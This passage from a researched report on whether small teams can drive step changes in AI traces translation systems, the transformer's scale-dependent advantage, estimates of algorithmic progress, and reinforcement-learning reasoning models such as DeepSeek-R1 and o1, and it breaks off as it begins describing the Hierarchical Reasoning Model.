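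Neither 2014 system beat the best phrase-based one. A later version that handled rare words better beat it by half a BLEU point on English-to-French. The yearly scores in Sennrich's *Neural Machine Translation* (2016) show that neural systems took longer to pull ahead on German. All the systems scored there are from the University of Edinburgh except the 2015 neural system, which came from Montréal. The syntax-based ones also used grammatical structure.

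| English-to-German BLEU | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

The best translation score rose from 20.3 to 22.0 between 2013 and 2015, or 0.85 points a year, and then by 2.7 points in 2016. By AI Impacts' formula, the neural system arrived about two years ahead of the earlier trend (2.7 ÷ 0.85 − 1 ≈ 2.2). That is a smaller jump than AlexNet's and a borderline step change at best, although these scores cover only one pair of languages.

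Three people, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, built Edinburgh's 2016 translation systems. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016), they report that human judges ranked their systems first or joint first in five of the eight translation directions they entered at that year's main contest. The team used attention and split rare words into fragments. They also made extra training data by machine-translating ordinary text, for example from German into English. Between English and German, this synthetic data alone added 3.4 to 5.7 BLEU points. One network took three weeks to train, and the team lacked the resources to train several independent ones and average them.

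Google's version came three months later. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) lists 31 authors, including two of the three from Google's 2014 paper. On simple sentences, the neural system made 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one. In a separate English-to-French test, people rated translations from 0 to 6 and gave the best phrase-based system 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translators 4.82.

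Much of Google's work went into problems that a research paper can leave unsolved, such as neural systems being slow, bad at rare words and prone to skipping parts of a sentence. Google trained its system on company data 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public datasets and ran it on chips it had designed, which made it several times faster. The translation company SYSTRAN published *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) the following month.

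Training used more hardware over time. Bahdanau and colleagues' longest run took about 10 card-days (a card-day is one graphics card running for a day), about the same as AlexNet. One of Sutskever and colleagues' networks took about 80, and a basic version of Google's took about 580. The cards differed, so these comparisons are rough. Still, three people with modest hardware could invent the method, and another three could win the main contest with it. A large company took two years from the first papers to build the product, which is closer to the gradual development that Greenblatt expects than to a sudden leap.

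The rest of the field adopted neural systems quickly. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) reports that only one neural system entered the contest in 2015 and that every entry was neural by 2017. The best English-to-German score each year showed nothing unusual until 2016, but someone following the neural systems separately would have had about two years' notice. Sutskever and colleagues had written in 2014 that their design was relatively unoptimised and had "much room for improvement".

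## How much of the progress in language models came from one architecture?

At the start of 2017, most leading translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time and used attention to look back over it. Eight researchers at Google then built the transformer, which kept attention but dropped the word-by-word processing (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). Nearly every leading language model since has used a version of it. If this design accounts for most of the later progress, it is a very strong precedent for a small team changing the course of AI. But its advantage seems to have grown with the size of the training run, so the companies that paid for ever larger runs share the credit.

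### How a transformer differs from an LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of model Sutskever and colleagues used for translation in 2014, reads a text in order and updates a running summary after each word. The summary is a list of numbers whose length is fixed. The network can't process the hundredth word until it has the summary from the ninety-ninth, so it wastes much of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the third word also has to survive 97 updates to affect the hundredth.

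A transformer processes all the words of a text together. Attention in each layer takes four steps:

1. The layer turns each word's numbers into three new sets, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what other information would help to interpret the word, the key encodes what the word can contribute to others, and the value is the content it passes on.
2. It compares each word's query with every word's key, which gives a score for how well they match.
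3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It gives each word a new set of numbers, the weighted average of all the values.

In the sentence "Ana lifted the kettle because it was whistling", the query for "it" might match the key for "kettle" best. If the score were 2 for "kettle" and 0 for the other seven words, "kettle" would get 51% of the weight and the others about 7% each. The new numbers for "it" would then mostly represent a kettle.

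Bahdanau and colleagues had already used this kind of weighted average to connect a translation with its source sentence, but they added it to a recurrent network, which reads words in order, as an LSTM does. The transformer also uses attention to connect the words within a sentence, and it has no recurrent network. Because attention alone ignores word order, the Google team added a signal marking each word's position to the numbers that represent the word.

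Attention also takes little computation on short texts. For n words represented by d numbers each, the work in a layer grows with n² × d in a transformer and with n × d² in a recurrent network. With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is about 1.3 million operations for the transformer and 13 million for the recurrent network. At 5,000 words, the transformer needs about ten times as many operations as the recurrent network. But during training it can process all the words in parallel, while the recurrent network has to take 5,000 steps in sequence.

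### Eight people and one machine

According to NVIDIA, the team set out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention and started testing the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer worked out how to match queries with keys. The other four, Niki Parmar, Llion Jones, Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, tried many variants and wrote most of the software, including a new codebase that made the experiments much faster.

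The finished models were cheap to train. The base version took 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics cards, and the big version took three and a half days. Vaswani and colleagues compared them with the best earlier systems on English-to-German translation:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
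| Google's 2016 system, several networks averaged | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several networks averaged | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In "Attention Is All You Need", the base transformer beat all earlier systems at English-to-German translation, using about a seventh of the compute of Google's single-network system from 2016. On English-to-French, it scored 38.1 BLEU, below the Google system's 39.9, and only the larger transformer set a record, at 41.8.

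The big transformer model took 28 GPU-days to train, against about 580 for a basic version of Google's 2016 system, although the GPUs differed. A university group could have afforded that. However, these figures cover only the final training runs. The small team also relied on a large company's hardware to train a great many variants that it didn't use, so it was not independent.

### An estimate of 22,000-fold progress

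Researchers often compare an old algorithm with a new one using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a score that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁸, the transformer's gain is 3. For language models, the score is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen.

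Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from all algorithmic progress together. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are a model's real parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time, and effective data is defined the same way. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the results. Under this formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction from 2014 to 2023. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so scaling contributed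 more than algorithms did.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of the field's algorithmic progress, a borderline step change at best. But their formula assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain could hardly vary with scale. It rose only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

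Ho and colleagues also advised caution about the total. No model in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they noted that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers in small training runs.

### The search for the missing gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, undoing one improvement at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

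Most of the effects were small. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing how each layer keeps its numbers in a manageable range. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67×, and a newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44×. The gains also overlapped, so four improvements whose separate gains multiply to 3.55× gave only 1.33× together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

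The improvements they measured between the LSTM and the modern transformer together gave a 7.9× gain. Adding published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76×, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They suspected that some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute in training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by a thousand at 10²⁵. Anyone who tested it only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would think the improvement was minor.

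Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text and plotted loss against compute. Some loss is unavoidable because no model can predict every word. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable loss by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the gap between them widened as the models grew. But a transformer with several of its newer parts removed improved almost as fast as the modern one.

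The other scale-dependent improvement they found is Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, named after a 2022 language model. Under the earlier advice, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. The Chinchilla researchers found that about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text works better. Their 2022 paper has 22 authors, and finding the mistake took many expensive training runs. According to Forethought, the two methods perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, so few developers with small compute budgets would have noticed the difference.

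### Most of the gain came from the transformer

The original version of the study accounted for a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes about 2,700× to scale-dependent changes and about 2.6× to everything else.

A later revision lowers the total to 3,360× at the compute budgets of 2023:

total gain ≈ 352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else)

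Because the gains multiply, we compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, Chinchilla scaling for about 16%, and all the other improvements together for about 12%. The combined gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Possible explanations in the revised paper include better data, many small innovations, and errors in its own measurements.

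A simpler calculation shows how a modest advantage can become so large. Forethought reports that in the original experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28× at 10¹⁷. If the gain grows as a constant power of compute, those two points give the exponent:

exponent = log(28 ÷ 6) ÷ log(10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.334

Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 2.2. At 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the base transformer used in 2017, the gain would be about 90×. At 10²³ FLOP, near the largest budgets in the original study, it would be:

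gain = 28 × (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷)^0.334 ≈ 2,800

This last figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with anything like that much compute.

The result also depends heavily on the starting points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, puts the first measurement at 6.3× and the second at 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would imply a gain of about 14,000× at 10²³. The curves in the revised paper imply that an LSTM would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP. They also imply that a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP using about 1/650 of the compute. This second ratio is smaller because that transformer would be much smaller, and the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

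### Why both estimates can be right

Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and keeps the same algorithm until 2025, while its compute rises from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP. By the rule above, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows from about 130× to 2,800×. Measured against LSTMs, the company's algorithm seems to have improved about 22-fold since the switch, even though it hasn't changed. Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to explain how the eight-month estimate could come mainly from two changes.

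One commenter on that essay doubted this explanation, arguing that Ho and colleagues had data on transformers of many sizes and dates, so they should have found no progress if later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. That is true in principle, but later models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In the revised study, one series of hypothetical transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, gets 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary transformer.

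According to Forethought, the original study's extrapolation gives a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of rising compute, but only 155× for a team that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155× comes from the switch to the transformer, so the team would have seen one large improvement and then very little.

### Doubts about the experiments

The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments were small. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any estimate at 10²³ FLOP requires extrapolating the curve by about six orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their estimate of the difference between the two curves by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the progress in all these cases, so that finding is much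 more reliable than any particular total.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline because, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and little time on large LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, achieves a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. That doesn't shrink the transformer's lead over the LSTMs of 2017, but it suggests that the decisive advance might have been possible without giving up recurrence.

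Forethought thinks the study understates scale dependence because of how it treats mixture-of-experts models. These models split part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word, so they can have far more parameters without using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2×. But *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), based on more than 300 trained models, reports a gain of over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, and Forethought cites another estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain increases with compute.

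This strengthens the case that algorithms and scaling work together but slightly weakens the case that one architecture was decisive. If mixture-of-experts models gave a 7× gain instead of 2×, the revised total would rise to about 12,000× and the transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 62%.

### Progress that the loss leaves out

The experiments measured how efficiently models learn to predict text, and people pay for models that are useful. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the sources of improvement into five categories:

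- **The core algorithm.** Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, Byrnes thinks all improvements since 2018 amount to less than 10×, or roughly 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New forms of attention need less memory, so models can work with whole books or large collections of code. Byrnes does not know how to put a number on this.
- **Fitting the software to the hardware.** Engineers can make a training run several times faster this way, but a chip cannot do more than 100% of the work it was built for, so these gains run out.
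- **Better data.** Companies pay experts to write training examples, and they train small models on the output of large ones.
- **New abilities.** Some methods, such as training on people's feedback or training models to reason before they answer, change what a model can do in ways that a saving in compute doesn't capture well.

Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, which makes it about 600 times cheaper after seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

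600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of hardware) × 8 (better data)

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year. The other three factors are Byrnes's guesses. Still, the breakdown shows that a 600-fold fall in cost doesn't require a 600-fold better algorithm. The comparison also leaves out the biggest change, the adoption of the transformer, because GPT-2 already was one.

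Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of the more than forty innovations the field has produced. Muon, an omitted method for adjusting parameters, may provide a gain of about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that the team wanted to explain the progress that Ho and colleagues had measured up to the first half of 2023, and that many of the listed innovations came later.

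People inside the industry give higher estimates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. He wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds improvements, usually of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and very occasionally 10×. Seven years at 4× would be about 16,000×, which Byrnes cannot reconcile with the modest changes to the transformer since 2018.

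Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the connections between them become a bottleneck, so it uses only 40% of the chips' capacity instead of 60%. If its engineers then get the figure back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5× algorithmic improvement, although from outside the company has just bought more compute. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the whole seven years. That seems the more natural reading, and it makes the disagreement smaller.

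Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI is higher still, at about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. It includes gains from better data and from training done after the initial text prediction. Ho doubts that architecture could explain such a rate. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar.

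*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses published results instead of small experiments. It finds that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over its sample period, while algorithmic improvements shared by the whole field added 7.5×. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), the study covered 809 models from 2022 to 2025, and scale explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. But developers differed by up to 61× in how much compute they needed to reach a given capability. Some companies may therefore have valuable methods that outsiders can't see, as Amodei's description would suggest.

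### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the clearest example of what scaling one design can do. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with a paper signed by 31 people. The two models had almost the same architecture, but GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs but was poor at most practical tasks without further training. GPT-3 could often translate a sentence or answer a trivia question when given a few examples in its instructions.

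Ho and colleagues attribute about 93% of the improvement in text prediction between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, and 7% to algorithms. So capability can also jump without a new learning algorithm.

But the scaling itself depended heavily on the transformer, which this way of dividing the credit hides. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. On the extrapolation above, an LSTM would have needed about 4,000 times as much to predict text equally well, or more than 10²⁷ FLOP, far beyond any company's means in 2020. It would also have had to process each training text one word at a time. Without the transformer, OpenAI would probably have had little reason to attempt a training run as large as GPT-3's.

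The transformer's advantage also depended on scale. In a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, its advantage over the LSTM was about sixfold, under 1% of what the extrapolation gives for 10²³. The eight authors produced the idea, the working code and a convincing first result, and they needed only one machine for the final training. Google published the design, so anyone could use it, and the rest of the gain went to companies that could afford to keep scaling. The transformer is good evidence that a small team can make such a discovery, but it is also evidence that the team would need frontier-scale compute to collect most of the benefit.

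The next important algorithm need not follow the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups do. If so, the record since 2017 is better evidence of where researchers were looking than of which algorithms exist.

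## Who produced the shift to reasoning models?

The next large gain in language models came from a new way of training transformers. A model trained only to predict text tends to answer immediately. A reasoning model first works through the problem at length in writing, trying approaches and looking for mistakes, before answering. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, compares this to multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do on paper but not on the spot. OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

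### How a model learns to reason

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards instead of from examples to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a very simple version that produced a model called R1-Zero:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests.
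2. It writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.
3. A checking program gives an attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A smaller rule, about layout, makes the answer easy to find.)
4. Training makes the words in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

How strongly an attempt counts depends on how it compares with the other 15:

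advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

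The starting model therefore has to succeed occasionally. If the training questions are all equally hard, a model that solves 15% of them will produce at least one right attempt in about 93% of the groups, while a model that solves one in a thousand will do so in fewer than 2%.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, or roughly 5.3 million attempts, its answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Its score on the AIME, an American exam for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the rise came suddenly after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

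### Two ideas from 2022

Small teams had published the main ideas behind reasoning models more than two years before o1. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper with nine authors, introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user's instructions lead the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The paper found that this method, which involved no new training, helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

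*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting begins to outperform standard prompting at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a third of what GPT-3 used. A team that could test the technique only on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

*STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, added the training loop. A model writes out its reasoning for many problems. When it gets one wrong, the researchers show it the correct answer, and it tries to write reasoning that leads there. They then train it on the reasoning that ended in correct answers, and repeat the process. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. This method also needed a competent starting model, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving even on arithmetic.

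The rough recipe was public from early 2022, which gives some support to Byrnes's view that a simple and valuable idea can go underused for years. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier versions of the method had stopped improving after a few rounds. Researchers were also drawn to more complicated alternatives. DeepSeek tried scoring each reasoning step separately, and a tree search inspired by Go-playing programs, before it gave up on both. But language models were much weaker in 2022, so the simple recipe might not have worked well then, no matter who tried it.

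### The teams at OpenAI and DeepSeek

In a Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew dates OpenAI's serious work on reasoning to 2021, about three years before o1. OpenAI's published credits for o1 list 21 "foundational contributors", 7 leaders and 47 core contributors, followed by many others. The foundational contributors include Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet and neural translation. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's eight authors, was among the leaders.

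Twenty-one people is about twice this report's limit for a small team. A smaller group may have run the decisive experiment, but the credits don't identify one.

DeepSeek's credits are more specific. DeepSeek lists 18 core contributors to R1 and credits two of them, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with jointly showing that rewarding correct final answers produces long reasoning. A third, Junxiao Song, proposed the rule for comparing attempts within a group. That rule reduced the computing resources needed for training, because the usual method requires a second network about as large as the model itself. The rule was not essential, since the usual method performed nearly as well in DeepSeek's tests once carefully tuned.

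Two or three people therefore did the founding work at DeepSeek, but they probably had a hint. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had announced that large-scale reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought worked, and that more of it kept improving the results. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, and its paper can be read as saying it did so before o1 came out. If so, DeepSeek found at least part of the method independently.

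### A cheap final stage on an expensive model

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek spent another $92,000 on example data and further training to make R1, the version meant for the public. The total of $294,000 leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

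The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reports DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million, which refers to the training of DeepSeek-V3, the language model R1 is based on. The whole reasoning stage therefore added about 5% to that cost.

We can also estimate the base model's compute. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of text:

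6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about ten times GPT-3's training compute. The base model may also have benefited from other companies' work. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them deliberately.

### What $30 could reproduce

Within about a week of R1's release, six researchers published a small replication called *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models learned to search for solutions and check them, but they didn't become good general-purpose chatbots. The Independent overstated the result when it described TinyZero as a reproduction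 of DeepSeek's chatbot for under $30.

According to the project's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *TinyZero* page, a base model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to learn reasoning. Everyone who replicated the result this cheaply started from a model that a large company had trained and released for free.

Gandhi and colleagues showed how much the choice of starting model matters. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, identical training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its work and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen such habits only if they sometimes appear in successful attempts.

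The researchers then trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the right habits, while meaningless filler of the same length did not help. So data could make up for a weakness in the base model. But the examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so even this small fix used a frontier lab's model.

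### Whether small models can learn it

The widest public test used the same basic recipe, with about 8,000 maths problems per run, on ten base models. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, report large gains on school-level problems for most of them, but the gains on the AIME varied much more. These are the scores, in per cent, before and after training for seven of the models:

| Base model | Parameters | School maths (GSM8K) | AIME 2024 |
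|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 36.7 → 49.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 billion | 88.2 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | 65.5 → 90.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 14 billion | 91.6 → 94.4 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24 billion | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

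Model size helps, but earlier training matters too. The 7-billion-parameter model previously trained to specialise in mathematics did almost as well on the AIME as a general model more than four times its size, while Llama, slightly larger than the mathematics model, gained nothing.

DeepSeek's own results on small models are mixed. It first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve. Yet the 7-billion-parameter maths model mentioned earlier reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, against 7.9% for the ordinary version.

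Small models learn much more easily from a large model's solutions than by trial and error. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model to imitate solutions written with R1, it scored 72.6%. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 28.9%, about three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Small models evidently have the capacity for much of the skill, but it is harder for them to discover it on their own.

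The method clearly needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, because that follows from how it works. The evidence that its advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did, is weaker. Forethought thinks the advantage probably does grow but calls the evidence suggestive, since nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain at different scales. The models in these tests differed in data as well as size.

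It is also unclear how much of the ability was already in the base model. Reinforcement learning might only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough tries. Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving the original and trained versions of a model up to 128 attempts at each problem. The trained version's solve rate was 13 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the number of attempts. In that experiment, at least, training did more than improve reliability.

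### How large the jump was

Forethought thinks this kind of training probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems, compared with 9 to 12% for GPT-4o, depending on the measurement. In competitive programming, o1 ranked above 89% of human contestants and GPT-4o above 11%.

AI Impacts' formula can turn the AIME gain into years, though only crudely, because the trend for ordinary models rests on two points. GPT-4o's May 2024 version scored 9.3% in DeepSeek's comparison, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0%. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, which would put o1 about four years ahead of the trend:

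(74.4 − 9.3) ÷ 15 − 0.33 years elapsed ≈ 4 years

But if the second point is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2% in December 2024, the trend is about 48 points a year and the estimated lead shrinks to one year. V3 came out after o1, so DeepSeek may already have been borrowing from the new approach, which makes the longer estimate somewhat more plausible.

The jump was smaller on other tests. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o scored 49.9%, Claude 65.0% and o1 77.3%. By the same calculation, o1 was only about half a year early. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which models already scored highly, o1 beat GPT-4o by less than 3 points. For some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview, the version OpenAI released first. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on unfamiliar visual puzzles, found that o1 scored modestly on them.

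So o1 was plausibly a step change in mathematics and competitive programming, but not in every area. Progress in mathematics stayed fast afterwards. In July 2025, ten months after o1's announcement, another OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder contest than the AIME. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a core team of three people spent two months on the final push. They relied on the work of the company's training, scaling and inference teams.

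### A small-team algorithm that needed a frontier-scale model

Both small teams and scale were necessary. The 2022 papers and the credits for R1-Zero suggest that a few people can invent and demonstrate such a method. But the strongest results came from companies that had already paid for very capable base models. None of the teams behind those results was independent in the sense used here, and o1's was probably not small.

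The shift to reasoning models is an even more favourable precedent for independent teams than the transformer was. To get the transformer's full benefit, a company had to train a new model from scratch at great expense. Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a model that is already trained, and companies now give some of these away. An independent team with a few hundred thousand dollars could therefore test a similar discovery on a model that cost millions to train, without asking the company that made it.

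OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Alibaba's Qwen team still released a reasoning model before the end of 2024 that scored 50% on the AIME. In January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published a full method and a model about as good as o1. It is unclear how long OpenAI had a working method before the announcement, because McGrew says only when the work began.

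McGrew says reasoning also spread to Google and Anthropic within "just a few months". But he thinks later improvements are harder for outsiders to find. He says academics now often write papers rediscovering what the frontier labs worked out long before.

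## What happens when small teams' alternatives to the transformer are tested at scale?

Training models to reason left the transformer in place, but other small teams have tried to replace it. Some of their models beat chatbots thousands of times larger on one kind of test. A good score on one test doesn't show that a design would make a good general-purpose model, and few small teams can afford a training run large enough to find out. But outsiders have checked some of these designs closely, and often found that the gain came from something other than what the inventors had emphasised.

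### Two tiny models and a puzzle test

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder for AI than the first.

In June 2025 nine researchers, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as DeepSeek's R1. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe it, HRM solves a puzzle without writing any reasoning in words:

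1. A fast module updates its internal numbers several times while a slow module stays fixed.
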